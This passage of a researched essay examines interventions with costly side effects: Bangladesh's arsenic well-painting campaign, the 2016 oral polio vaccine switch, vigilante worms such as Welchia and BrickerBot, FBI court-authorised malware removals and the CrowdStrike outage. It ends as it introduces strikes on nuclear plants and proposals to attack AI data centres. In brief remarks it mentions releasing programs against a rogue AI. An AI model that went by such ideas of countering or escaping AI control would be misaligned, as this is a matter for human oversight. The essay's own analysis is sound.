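The newest HEALS results, published in November 2025, partly avoid this problem because they follow changes in each person's exposure. The researchers measured arsenic in participants' urine up to six times between 2000 and 2018, and the average fell by more than half. People who went from high to low exposure were half as likely to die of chronic disease as people whose exposure stayed high, according to the US National Institutes of Health's summary, *Arsenic reduction linked to lower risk of death* (2025). Their death rate was about the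 same as that of people whose exposure had always been low. In Columbia Climate School's *Reducing Arsenic in Drinking Water Cuts Risk of Death* (2025), Lex van Geen, one of the lead researchers, compares the effect to that of giving up smoking.

People were not randomly assigned to switch wells, though, so those who switched may have been better off or more careful about their health in ways the researchers' adjustments for education, smoking and weight did not capture. The true benefit is probably somewhat smaller than a halving, but very unlikely to be zero. In the Chilean region, where people had drunk water with about 500 µg/l, cancers from arsenic caused 5–10% of all deaths over age 30.

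If the HEALS result is even roughly right, much of the harm to adults is reversible, which few people expected of a poison whose effects take so long to appear. The harm to children may not be reversible. Columbia Magazine reports that researchers think the effects on early brain development are permanent, although Buchmann and colleagues say the best-known study of this has the same difficulty with richer and poorer villages.

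### Red wells and green wells

After 1999, testers went from village to village and painted 1.4 million wells red for unsafe and 3.5 million green for safe. Officials urged families to stop drinking from the red ones. An estimated 88% of contaminated wells were within 100 metres of a safe one, and Wu and colleagues cite estimates that 30–50% of households with a high-arsenic well switched to a neighbour's. In 2002, 64% of women knew about arsenic poisoning but only 13% knew that it could kill, according to *Access to Drinking-water and Arsenicosis in Bangladesh* (Caldwell, Smith and colleagues, 2006).

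Leaving a red well reduced people's exposure to arsenic but could increase their exposure to germs. People who fetch water from further away drink less of it and store it longer, which gives dirty hands and cups more time to contaminate it. In Araihazar, families who switched wells spent fifteen times as long fetching water. Some people elsewhere went back to ponds. The government's 2004 policy encouraged this by preferring surface water to groundwater, partly because of an unfounded fear that the deep wells also contained arsenic. Most rural families had stopped filtering and treating their water once they had wells, so they could no longer fall back on those habits.

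A green well, low in arsenic, could still be more contaminated with sewage than a red one. Wu and colleagues compared about 60,000 episodes of childhood diarrhoea in 142 villages with the arsenic in local wells. Among shallow wells, those with the least arsenic were associated with a 26% increase in the likelihood of diarrhoea, and those with moderately low arsenic with an 11% increase. This is probably because low-arsenic water tends to lack the layer of fine sediment that often lies above high-arsenic water and keeps sewage out. However, only 239 of the shallow wells used by families with children were low in arsenic, and the researchers did not know exactly who drank from which well.

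### The study of child deaths

Field, Glennerster and Hussam were the first to ask whether the campaign had killed children, in *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water* (2011). The 2019 version by Buchmann and colleagues is an expanded draft of the same work and has circulated for years as a working paper without peer review.

The economists used the patchiness of the arsenic as a natural experiment, since within a village it is largely chance which families have a contaminated shallow well nearest to them. They surveyed households in 162 villages in Barisal, a heavily affected district in the south, and tested each household's nearest well. They compared child deaths in families with contaminated and clean wells, before and after 2000. Anything that changed for the whole village should affect both groups equally, so a gap that opens only after the campaign is probably due to it.

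Before 1999 the two groups had almost identical death rates. Afterwards, children in households with contaminated wells were 5.2 percentage points more likely to die before age five, an increase of 46%. The increase was concentrated among families with no deep well within 400 metres, which is consistent with the idea that the lack of a convenient clean source caused it.

The paper's design is good, but its estimate is uncertain, with a standard error that implies a 95% range from about 13% to 80%. With the full set of controls, the estimated effect of deep wells on deaths under five is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The economists also measured arsenic in 2009 rather than when the testers came. Classifying households by what families reported about their wells matched the economists' own tests only 66% of the time.

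A 46% increase in child deaths is also surprisingly large. Diarrhoea caused about a quarter of deaths under five in 2000, so deaths from diarrhoea would have had to nearly triple in these families to account for the whole increase. An earlier estimate was that abandoning shallow wells would raise the risk of diarrhoeal disease by only 20%. Some increase is plausible, but 46% may well be too high.

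Some evidence, however, suggests that the campaign helped the youngest children. Ideas for India's *Water quality awareness and behaviour change* describes a study in which mothers in contaminated areas breastfed for longer after the campaign, and infant health improved. Babies who drink only breast milk are not exposed to dirty water, so this could be true even if the campaign harmed toddlers. The Barisal estimate for deaths in the first year is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

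The weakest part of Buchmann and colleagues' paper is the claim that arsenic had no measurable effect on adult life expectancy. They found that adults in households with contaminated wells began to die at a 27% higher rate after 2000, and they blame the new water sources. But delayed arsenic disease would produce the same pattern, because families had been drinking from these wells since the 1970s and 1980s and arsenic-related cancers take more than 20 years to appear.

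### Which red wells were worth leaving

Whether a family was safer leaving a well depends heavily on how much arsenic it contained, which red paint did not show. Smith and colleagues cite estimates that a lifetime of drinking water at 50 µg/l gives about a 1 in 100 chance of cancer, while at 500 µg/l about 1 person in 10 may die of it. If leaving a well really causes 5 in 100 young children to die, a family with small children should have kept a well at 60 µg/l if the only alternative was a pond. At 500 µg/l, leaving looks much better, especially for adults. These cancer figures omit heart disease, so they understate the case for switching.

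*Cutaneous Malignancy due to Arsenicosis in Bangladesh* reports a national survey in which about 22 million people were drinking water with more than 50 µg/l of arsenic, but only 5.6 million of them were drinking water above 200. Officials could have dealt with the worst wells first and built deep wells before telling everyone else to switch water sources. Smith and colleagues had argued in 2000 that relief could not wait for more surveys and that doing nothing was the worst option. They were right about the urgency, and they recommended deep wells and neighbours' wells. But they also called the response "clear-cut: provide arsenic-free water", which left out that people had dug the wells to avoid disease from surface water.

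### How many lives the wells saved

Between 1960 and 1996, the death rate among Bangladeshi children under five fell from 247 to 112 per thousand. Atkins and colleagues credit the wells with at least part of this, but the direct evidence is poor. *Effects of Source- versus Household Contamination of Tubewell Water on Child Diarrhea* notes that studies in the 1970s, when the wells were being installed, failed to find less cholera or diarrhoea among well users than among people who drank surface water. Families may have contaminated the water at home, and some wells themselves contained faecal bacteria. Over the same decades, health workers also introduced oral rehydration salts, a cheap treatment for diarrhoea, and Wu and colleagues think such treatments played an important part in the decline.

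This dispute is connected to the one about Barisal, because abandoning the wells could have caused a large rise in deaths only if the wells had been saving many lives. Anyone who accepts the 46% figure as a criticism of the correction should therefore also accept it as evidence for the original programme. The wells probably saved a substantial number of children, but nobody can say with any confidence how many, or whether that number exceeds the deaths from arsenic.

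### What a small testing programme would have found

Judging the failure to test does not require that comparison, because testing would not have meant giving up the wells. If only one well in ten had been contaminated, far below the real share, the chance that 50 randomly chosen wells would all be clean would have been 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The sample would have had to cover the whole country, since contamination varies greatly between districts, but a few hundred tests would have been ample. Chemists had known how to detect arsenic since the nineteenth century.

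After the first bad result, every well would have needed testing, because one clean well is weak evidence that the well next door is clean. That is a bigger job, but a feasible one. In 2012–2013, ten local women tested all 50,000 wells in the Araihazar region with field kits, according to Lopez, writing for the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences.

A pilot programme that only monitored people's health would have missed the arsenic, because the skin lesions take about ten years to appear. The planners needed to test the water for a broad list of known poisons, including ones they had no particular reason to expect. The best time was the 1970s, when UNICEF could have made a test a condition of its funding. During the 1980s private drillers took over most of the work, and UNICEF lost the power to require tests just as doctors in Calcutta were seeing the first patients.

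## The polio vaccine switch of 2016: a protection withdrawn everywhere at once

In late April 2016, 155 countries and territories switched from an oral polio vaccine that covered all three types of the virus to one that left out type 2. The wild type 2 virus had disappeared, and the only remaining type 2 cases came from the vaccine itself. Over the next eight years, type 2 outbreaks paralysed more than 3,300 children.

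The switch, as health workers call it, took away a protection, whereas toads and tube wells were things that people added. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes the WHO, UNICEF, Rotary and the Gates Foundation, organized it. The GPEI set conditions in advance and went ahead although several were unmet.

### How the oral vaccine can cause polio

The oral vaccine contains live but weakened polioviruses. They multiply in a child's gut, make the child immune and pass out in the stool. Other children nearby catch them, and some become immune too. The injected vaccine contains killed virus. It protects a child from paralysis but does much less to stop the virus from spreading.

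The weakened virus mutates as it multiplies and can regain its power to damage nerves. Sometimes this happens within one child, and the virus paralyses that child or a close contact. *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024) reports that about 200 to 400 people a year worldwide were paralysed this way before the switch. The virus can also pass from child to child for months in a place where few are immune, until it spreads and paralyses just as wild virus does. High vaccination coverage prevents these vaccine-derived outbreaks by leaving too few children who can be infected.

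Type 2 became the main source of outbreaks partly because of how health workers used the vaccine. The type 2 component can weaken the immune response to the other two types, so from 2005 many mass campaigns used vaccines without it, while routine clinics kept giving all three types. In areas with weak clinics, type 2 vaccine virus therefore kept entering populations that were losing their immunity to it. In northern Nigeria, only 11 of 34 campaigns between March 2005 and June 2014 included type 2 (Wassilak, Mohamed and Bigouette, *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024*, 2025). Nigeria recorded 403 cases of vaccine-derived type 2 polio between 2005 and 2011. Worldwide, type 2 caused more than 97% of the 686 outbreak cases found since 2006 (*Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine*, 2015). Nobody had detected the wild type 2 virus since 1999.

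### Why every country had to stop together

Children born after the withdrawal would have no gut immunity to type 2. If a neighbouring country kept using the old vaccine, type 2 virus shed by its children could cross the border and spread among those without gut immunity. Using a forgotten box of the old vaccine could have the same effect. The danger would grow each year, as more children were born and older children's immunity faded.

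GPEI therefore planned the switch for a single window, from 17 April to 1 May 2016. The old vaccine was in several hundred thousand facilities, according to *Monitoring and Validation of the Global Replacement of tOPV with bOPV* (Farrell, Hampton and colleagues, 2017). Governments had to collect and destroy what remained. Most governments checked fewer than 30% of their local health facilities, and inspectors found substantial amounts of the old vaccine in the facilities they checked.

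Leftover vials seem to have done little harm, though they may have started Pakistan's 2019 outbreak. Investigators never found proof that anyone there had used the old vaccine. The larger drawback of acting everywhere at once was that GPEI could not try the withdrawal in one region and learn from the result.

### The conditions set beforehand

Molodecky and Sutter compared GPEI's main conditions with what countries had achieved by April 2016.

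| Condition | Position at the switch |
|---|---|
| Wild type 2 virus certified as eradicated | Met in September 2015 |
| Enough of the new two-type vaccine | Met |
| No type 2 outbreak lasting six months or more | Not met: one known outbreak in Nigeria, and seven undetected |
| At least one dose of injected vaccine in every country's schedule | Not met: about half the necessary doses available |
| Emergency stock of type 2 vaccine | 519 million doses, against a planned 750 million |
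| Routine vaccination rising by 10% a year in the riskiest countries | Not met |
| High immunity to type 2 everywhere | Gaps remained, and GPEI had not defined "high" clearly |

Officials learned of the outbreak in Nigeria in late April 2016, when the switch was already under way, from sewage samples taken in March. The rules had required them to look for persistent outbreaks between March and September 2015, and to postpone the switch until at least April 2017 if they found one, but did not cover an outbreak found after September. Surveillance also failed in the Philippines, where type 2 virus had probably been circulating since 2014 but nobody found it until 2019.

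The shortage of injected vaccine was different, because GPEI had known about it since 2015 and went ahead with the switch anyway. GPEI gave priority to countries with a history of type 2 outbreaks or with wild polio. Angola and Ghana had neither and had to wait, and later outbreaks paralysed 141 children in Angola and 33 in Ghana.

GPEI also rushed its campaigns to raise immunity. The Democratic Republic of the Congo went nearly a year without a type 2 vaccination campaign, then held two in March and April 2016. Those campaigns left enough children unvaccinated for the vaccine virus to keep spreading. Health workers discovered the resulting outbreaks about a year later, and the country has since reported more than 700 cases.

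### From apparent success to a thousand cases a year

The first results were good. The number of countries detecting type 2 virus fell from 46 in early 2016 to seven in early 2017, according to *Virologic Monitoring of Poliovirus Type 2*. Roland Sutter, who then worked on polio at the WHO, announced the results in an article called *Study shows "the switch" was a success*. Only four countries had known outbreaks in the first two years, but the number then rose quickly.

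| Year after the switch (May to April) | Type 2 outbreak cases | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Third, 2018–19 | 84 | 7 |
| Fourth, 2019–20 | 544 | 21 |
| Fifth, 2020–21 | More than 1,000 | 24 |
| Sixth, 2021–22 | 758 | 20 |
| Seventh, 2022–23 | 601 | 20 |

By April 2024, GPEI had spent more than $1.8 billion on responding to outbreaks. Type 2 outbreaks had paralysed 318 children between January 2010 and the switch, and Molodecky and Sutter describe the rise after the switch as tenfold. The period after the switch was longer, though, so the increase per year was about eightfold.

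GPEI's fallback was an emergency vaccine, mOPV2, which contained only live type 2 virus and could therefore start the same kind of outbreak it was used to stop. The risk was higher when a campaign missed many children, because the live virus could then spread among them. Wassilak and colleagues count 51 new vaccine-derived strains that emerged after mOPV2 campaigns. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 22 of the 26 strains found by 2024 came from type 2 vaccine used within the country.

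The limited stock made patchy campaigns more likely. Manufacturers had stopped making type 2 vaccine in bulk, partly because of strict new rules on containing the virus. By mid-2017, GPEI had halved the recommended number and size of campaigns and told governments that smaller campaigns reduced the risk of starting new outbreaks. Responders used about 110 million doses in the fourth year, nearly the same as in the third, although cases had increased more than sixfold. That year, 42% of virus detections came from outside the areas campaigns had covered.

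Pakistan and Syria had quickly stopped their early outbreaks with large campaigns that followed the original guidelines. Molodecky and Sutter conclude from this that the failure came mainly from the inability to end outbreaks, and less from the number of new ones the emergency vaccine started.

### Why nobody changed course

Modelling in *Managing the risk of circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus during the endgame* had shown that outbreaks would follow the switch unless campaigns first raised immunity to type 2. About six months after the switch, Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens (2017), in *Lessons From Globally Coordinated Cessation of Serotype 2 Oral Poliovirus Vaccine*, found continued spread in places that had not held enough campaigns. They warned that using the emergency vaccine too timidly could lead to uncontrolled outbreaks.

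GPEI did not commission a formal evaluation until 2023. A draft released for comment in 2024 called the switch an "unqualified failure", as Roberts reported in *‘Unqualified failure’ in polio vaccine policy left thousands of kids paralyzed*. The final version, published that September, dropped "unqualified" but still called the switch a failure. Sutter, one of its two authors, had earlier announced the switch's success. He had more reason than most to defend it, which makes the verdict more credible.

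The evaluation blames GPEI's leaders for failing to recognize how serious the problem was and correct it. They had no definition of failure, no scheduled review and no alternative plan. GPEI's *Annex 1* (2024), a supplement to the draft, adds that the initiative changed heads in December 2014 and again in February 2016, less than three months before the switch. Many officials also treated vaccine-derived outbreaks as less urgent than wild polio, although the viruses are equally dangerous. Later, some governments delayed campaigns to wait for a safer vaccine still in development.

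By the time the problem was obvious, reversing the switch was difficult. Countries had destroyed the old vaccine, and GPEI's partners had to ask for some type 2 production to restart in 2019. Each year, more children lacked gut immunity to type 2, so returning the live virus to routine use would have become riskier unless coverage was high. Before the switch, modellers had recommended that countries resume routine use if cases passed a set threshold, but GPEI's strategy for 2022–2026 does not include that option.

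### Would it have been better to keep type 2?

In its reply to the evaluation, GPEI's *OPV Cessation* accepts shortcomings before and after the switch but defends the decision as based on the best evidence available. It says immunity in some places proved lower than anyone had estimated. It also points out that the type 2 component had been directly paralysing about 200 people a year, apart from any outbreaks. The evaluation's tenfold comparison does not include those people.

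Including them weakens the argument against the switch but does not overturn it. GPEI attributes up to 38% of direct vaccine paralysis to type 2. Applying that share to the evaluation's lowest estimate of the total gives about 80 cases a year instead of 200. Outbreaks before the switch added about 50 a year. Eight more years of the old vaccine would therefore have paralysed roughly 1,000 to 2,000 people, compared with more than 3,300 in the outbreaks that followed its withdrawal. This comparison is rough. Outbreaks might have become more common under the old vaccine too, because preventive campaigns were declining. But surveillance misses some outbreak cases, and the emergency vaccine also caused some direct paralysis.

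The most useful model of the alternatives is by Thompson, Kalkowska and Badizadegan (2023), in *Looking back at prospective modeling of outbreak response strategies*. They started from conditions at the end of 2016 and ran each scenario 100 times. The results below assume that every country used the injected vaccine.

| Outbreak response | Emergency vaccine | Chance that type 2 stops spreading by the end of 2026 | Average outbreak cases, 2016–2026 |
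|---|---|---|---|
| As carried out | mOPV2 | 34% | 14,000 |
| As carried out | An ideal vaccine that never reverts | 64% | 5,300 |
| As recommended | mOPV2 | 89% | 350 |
| As recommended | An ideal vaccine that never reverts | 100% | 140 |

The recommended response meant four to six rounds of vaccination over a wide area, with each round reaching 80% of children. On average it used about half as much mOPV2 over the whole period, because it ended outbreaks sooner. Holding small campaigns to save vaccine therefore probably used more of it in the end. But the model does not show that the recommended response was possible everywhere. The team assumed that actual campaigns in the worst places reached as few as 15% of children, and in some areas armed groups kept vaccinators out.

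The model also helps to judge the condition that GPEI waived. Thompson and her colleagues had not asked for the injected vaccine beforehand, since it does little to stop transmission. But when they removed it from poorer countries' schedules in the model, with the response as carried out, average cases rose from 14,000 to 63,000. GPEI's annex cites this work as evidence that more than 50,000 children can walk because of the injected vaccine. That claim is too confident, because the model's averages include runs in which outbreaks reached India or Bangladesh, which has not happened, and countries had reported only about 3,700 cases by the end of 2024. The injected vaccine very probably prevented many cases, but the number is unknown.

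None of these scenarios leaves type 2 in the vaccine or postpones the switch. An earlier model, *Health and economic consequences of different options*, compared later dates. In that model, withdrawing type 2 in 2016 led to the least direct paralysis from that type, but withdrawing types 2 and 3 together in 2017 led to the least direct paralysis overall. The model assumed that enough vaccination campaigns would come before the withdrawal to prevent outbreaks, whenever it happened, so it could not show what benefit a delay might have had.

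Keeping the old vaccine for another year would have paralysed up to about 250 people. Assuming a successful switch would have avoided nearly all of the 3,300 later cases, the delay would have been worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by about 8 percentage points. More injected vaccine and better-spaced campaigns in the Congo might have done that. An extra year would have helped less in countries that could not run good campaigns, and according to the evaluation, the switch failed mainly because of that weakness.

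### The more stable vaccine

Governments had been waiting for a safer vaccine, nOPV2. Its developers altered the weakened type 2 virus so that it is less likely to regain the ability to cause paralysis. The WHO authorized nOPV2 for emergency use in November 2020, and campaigns began in March 2021. GPEI says that health workers have given more than 1.2 billion doses in 42 countries.

Wassilak and colleagues count 19 new strains after nOPV2 campaigns up to March 2025, or about one for every 60 million doses. The rate was probably several times higher for mOPV2, which started 51 strains with far fewer doses. Some recent nOPV2 strains may still be undetected, which would narrow the gap. nOPV2 also seems to spread less from child to child, so campaigns may have to reach more children directly. In Thompson's model, a version of nOPV2 that sometimes reverts did no better than mOPV2 unless campaigns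 improved.

Cases have fallen far below their 2020 peak of 1,082. From January to October 2025, 13 countries reported 151 cases of vaccine-derived polio, according to The Independent's *Malawi vaccinates a new generation of children against polio*. Malawi found type 2 virus in Blantyre's sewage and then in children. Between April and June 2026 it held three national rounds of nOPV2 vaccination that reached more than 7 million children, according to a WHO statement in Zawya's *Together for Every Child*. In August 2026 the WHO declared polio outbreaks over in five African countries (Ileyemi, 2026, *WHO declares polio outbreaks over in five African countries*). The progress is fragile because donors cut GPEI's funding in 2025, which has forced it to reduce its field staff.

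### Conditions for the next withdrawal

GPEI still intends to withdraw the rest of the oral vaccine eventually. Under a proposal by Molodecky and Sutter, independent certifiers would first have to confirm that wild polio is gone, and no vaccine-derived outbreak of any type could have lasted more than six months. GPEI would also have to show that it can end such outbreaks within a further six months. Molodecky and Sutter want vaccine stocks large enough for the worst case, and they want manufacturers to keep producing the vaccine for at least five years after the withdrawal so that countries could reverse it. GPEI would define failure in advance, ask a team of critics to look for flaws in the plan, check progress every three months and reach a verdict after two years.

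They also suggest withdrawing the vaccine region by region, starting where the risk is lowest. Countries still using the oral vaccine could then export its virus to those that have stopped, which a synchronized switch was meant to prevent. Egypt's experience suggests that well-vaccinated countries can cope with this. More than 95% of its children receive routine vaccines, and although inspectors found type 2 virus in sewage across the country between 2020 and 2022, no child there was reported paralysed. A phased withdrawal would let GPEI stop after a bad result in the first region.

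A second failure could be much worse, because type 1 paralyses about one in 200 people it infects, compared with one in 2,000 for type 2. *Increasing Population Immunity Prior to Globally-Coordinated Cessation of Bivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine* found that stopping the vaccine in 2027 without extra campaigns first would make type 1 cases rise rapidly. Molodecky and Sutter estimated in 2024 that meeting their conditions would take at least five years of maximum effort, so the vaccine could not be withdrawn before 2029.

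## Computer programs released to repair or disable other people's machines

In August 2003 someone released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, to remove another worm called Blaster, which was spreading through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The new worm, which security companies called Welchia or Nachi, entered computers through the same flaw, deleted any copy of Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Bekker (2003) wrote in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* that it was apparently "a misguided attempt to do good".

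A single person can alter thousands of computers in a few days without asking anybody, whereas the polio switch needed governments all over the world to act together.

### Welchia and the networks it flooded

Welchia's design was careful in some ways. It had a narrow target, it downloaded the patch from Microsoft's own website, and its author programmed it to delete itself on 1 January 2004.

The program caused trouble when it looked for more machines to repair. Each copy sent small signals, called pings, to see which other computers were switched on. One copy's pings are trivial, but computers on an office network share connections. If each copy sent 200 pings a second (an invented figure), 5,000 copies in one company would send a million a second, even though a test on one machine would show nothing unusual.

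Theresa Rowe, who ran technology services at Oakland University in Michigan, told other universities on 19 August that the worm had "effectively stopped all traffic" on her network, though a power cut had added to the damage (Rowe (2003), in *Re: Urgent: Welchi/Nachi worm and ICMP*). According to the trade blog Smarter MSP, Welchia also shut down the US Navy's unclassified computer system, disrupted visa processing at the State Department and forced Air Canada to check in passengers by hand. Blaster had not infected the Navy's computers. They were presumably vulnerable, since Welchia got in, so Welchia may have prevented a later infection, but it caused an immediate breakdown.

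ITWeb reported at the time that, according to the security company Symantec, the flood of traffic from Welchia was also preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster. Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* says that Welchia installed the patch improperly, so owners could not assume that their computers were safe.

Welchia's end date did little to limit this harm, because the worst disruption came in the first days, more than four months before the worm was due to stop. A slower search for machines would have caused less traffic, but Blaster would then have reached many of them first. Welchia probably protected some computers, but there is no reliable count.

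### BrickerBot's "chemotherapy"

In late 2016 criminals used a program called Mirai to take over many web cameras, home routers and similar devices. They combined these into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under one controller, and used it to force websites and internet companies offline by flooding them with traffic. According to the security company F5, these attacks prompted the project that became known as BrickerBot.

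BrickerBot's creator, who called himself the Janit0r, wanted to put insecure devices out of criminals' reach. He said that BrickerBot first tried to secure a device without damaging it, and disabled the device only as "plan B", according to Help Net Security's *BrickerBot bricked 2 million IoT devices, its author claims*. It disabled devices by wiping their storage, and researchers told Silicon UK that in some cases even a factory reset could not restore them.

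He called the project "Internet Chemotherapy", after a harsh treatment for a worse disease. In remarks that Gizmodo quoted, he argued that a car or power tool whose safety feature failed nine times out of ten would come off the market at once, and that internet devices should be treated the same way.

His case has some merit, because a hijacked camera harms strangers and its owner usually doesn't know. But in a car recall the manufacturer pays and the driver gets a safe car back, whereas BrickerBot's victims lost a working device and often had to replace it themselves. They also didn't necessarily blame the manufacturer. When modems failed in April 2017 at Sierra Tel, a Californian internet provider, the company blamed "a malicious hacking event", according to Tripwire.

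Sierra Tel's customers filled its offices to exchange their modems, and replacements soon ran out. Repairs took nearly two weeks. The cause of the failures is still unclear. According to SC Media, the Janit0r said that BrickerBot had been active on the network at the time, but that other malware had just infected the same modems.

### How much BrickerBot destroyed

The totals all come from the Janit0r himself. He claimed to have disabled about 200,000 devices by January 2017 and more than two million by late April. *BrickerBot creator retires after bricking 10 million IoT devices* (Pascu, 2017) reports that he claimed more than 10 million when he announced his retirement that December.

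Researchers could confirm much less. The security company Radware set up a decoy device and recorded 1,895 attempts to destroy it in four days (*BrickerBot Results In Permanent Denial-of-Service*). This shows that the program was real and persistent, but a decoy can record only attacks on itself. The US government alert *BrickerBot Permanent Denial-of-Service Attack (Update A)* (ICS-CERT, 2017) relied on public reports, including Radware's, so it adds no independent confirmation.

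Estimates of the size of a July 2017 outage in India differed widely. The Janit0r claimed responsibility for an attack that cut off more than 60,000 modems and routers belonging to two state-owned providers, BSNL and MTNL. Bose, in *Was It "BrickerBot"?*, gives 60,000 for BSNL alone and about 10,000 customers for MTNL. But BSNL's chairman, who had a reason to play the damage down, put his company's figure at nearly 2,000, according to domain-b's *BSNL asks internet users to change password after malware attack* (2017). The Janit0r had a reason to exaggerate the damage.

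Even if the claim of 10 million is right, the benefit did not last, because destroying old devices does not stop manufacturers from selling new insecure ones. In March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets descended from Mirai, which had infected at least three million devices, many of them cheap, off-brand television boxes. The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026) links two of the botnets to a record attack of 31.4 terabits per second.

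The authorities disrupted the servers that controlled the botnets and left the devices working. Criminals may take over the same devices again.

### Why the authors could not control the results

Someone who writes such a program can test it on only a few of the machines it will reach. If a fault affects one machine in 1,000, a test on 100 randomly chosen machines will miss it about 90% of the time, but the fault would affect about 2,000 machines if the program reached two million. Welchia's main fault was even harder to find because it appeared only when many copies ran on the same network.

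Whoever releases such a program also sees little of what happens afterwards. The Janit0r did not know whether he had caused the Sierra Tel outage, and he had no way of knowing whether a modem he destroyed carried somebody's emergency calls. Silicon UK quoted him admitting that he had "no idea" how far the insecurity went. Owners can't tell a well-meant intrusion from a hostile one, so their technicians have to treat both as attacks.

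Stopping such a program may not undo the damage or end the attacks. The Janit0r could stop his own BrickerBot attacks, but he could not restore the devices he had wiped. Slashdot's *Author of BrickerBot Malware Retires, Says He Bricked 10 Million IoT Devices* reports that he also published BrickerBot's code when he retired, which allowed criminals to reuse it. After that, he could not guarantee that the attacks would end. Programs people have proposed releasing against a rogue AI would raise the same problems.

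### Clean-ups with a court's permission

American courts have allowed the FBI to enter private computers for narrower purposes. In early 2021 hackers broke into thousands of e-mail servers running Microsoft Exchange and left web shells, small pieces of code that let them return. Microsoft and others published patches and detection tools, and many owners cleaned their servers, but hundreds of web shells remained at the end of March. On 13 April the FBI deleted those belonging to one early hacking group.

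The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* describes a limited operation. Each web shell had its own known location, and the FBI's command was designed to delete only that file. The FBI did not install the missing patch or look for other malware, so hackers could still get back in. It acted without the owners' consent, as TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* noted, and tried to notify them afterwards by e-mail or through their internet providers.

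| Operation | Machines in the United States | What the FBI changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange, April 2021 | Hundreds of servers | Deleted one group's web shells | Unpatched flaws and any other malware |
| PlugX, August 2024 to January 2025 | About 4,258 computers and networks | Deleted one version of a spying program | A risk of reinfection |
| Masquerade, April 2026 | Thousands of routers | Restored safe settings and blocked the intruders' way back | Old routers that needed replacing |

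PlugX is the closest comparison with Welchia, because private researchers could have cleaned the infected machines themselves and chose not to. The French company Sekoia had gained control of an internet address from which the malware received commands. Sekoia found that the malware could be commanded to delete itself, but left the decision to do so to national authorities because of the legal risks, according to Security Affairs. Each participating country then chose which networks to clean.

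The FBI tested the commands first and worked under nine warrants, the last of which expired on 3 January 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that the commands did not affect the computers' legitimate functions. That assurance comes from the department that ran the operation and waited until January to tell the public about it.

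This caution limited the clean-up's reach. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reported that researchers had observed about 2.5 million PlugX infections worldwide, while the international campaign sent clean-up commands to 5,539 internet addresses. Infections and addresses are different units, but the campaign clearly reached only a small share. heise online's *Botnet Plug-X* reported that Germany's effort had stalled. A self-spreading cure might have reached far more machines, but nobody could have stopped it if it went wrong.

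Operation Masquerade removed settings that Russian military intelligence had used to steal passwords through home and office routers. The government tested its commands extensively on the affected hardware and software before sending them. Owners can undo the changes with the router's reset button, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*. However, iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* notes that owners did not know about the operation beforehand.

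Sometimes the authorities can avoid touching victims' machines. In August 2026 they disabled two Chinese hacking tools by seizing internet addresses the tools needed to work (Help Net Security's *FBI takes down China-linked hacking network behind attacks on NASA* (2026)). That November they removed Gootloader, malware that gave ransomware gangs a way into computers, from more than 100 servers and also seized the addresses that controlled it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). The FBI had identified more than 1,000 infected websites by October, but one server can host many sites, so it is unclear what share the operation cleaned.

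### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

An update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in one morning, even though the company had its customers' permission, knew which machines it was updating and could withdraw the update. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

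CrowdStrike updated its protection program, Falcon, in two ways. It released new versions in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small files describing new patterns of attack, but without staging, because they were meant to provide a quick response.

One such file went out at 04:09 UTC on 19 July. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a file format that called for 21 data fields when Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value in the last field, so Falcon had never needed to read it. The new file required a particular value there, and Falcon tried to read past the end of its list. Because part of Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

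CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch because they also accepted any value in the last field. A checking program, built on the mistaken assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 values, approved the new file. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company trusted that check, the tests from March and the success of the four earlier files of this type. The earlier files were poor evidence because none of them had used the faulty part.

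CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that came online later but did not repair those already stuck in a restart loop. The number of computers online did not return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July.

CrowdStrike now tests every new file and releases it to successively larger groups of computers, pausing after each step to check for crashes and other problems. It can withdraw the file at any stage, and customers can choose when and where to accept it. If the July file had gone first to 1% of the computers it eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. A few dozen crashes would probably have been enough to reveal the fault.

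Staged release catches only faults that appear during the pauses between stages, so it would miss a harm as slow as arsenic poisoning. It also leaves later groups without the new protection for a while, which could be dangerous during a fast-moving attack. In July 2024 the delay would have done little harm, because the file was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques.

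## Attacking dangerous facilities: nuclear plants in Iraq and Iran, and proposals to sabotage AI projects

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France but not yet started. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for an atomic bomb. Israel also bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran in 2025 and 2026. Some AI researchers now want governments to be ready to attack data centres, the buildings where companies train AI systems on specialized chips.

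The effect of bombing a nuclear plant, unlike that of sealing a gas well, depends heavily on how the target government responds. That government can rebuild the plant in a hidden place, spend more on it than before, or retaliate.

### Osirak and the programme that followed

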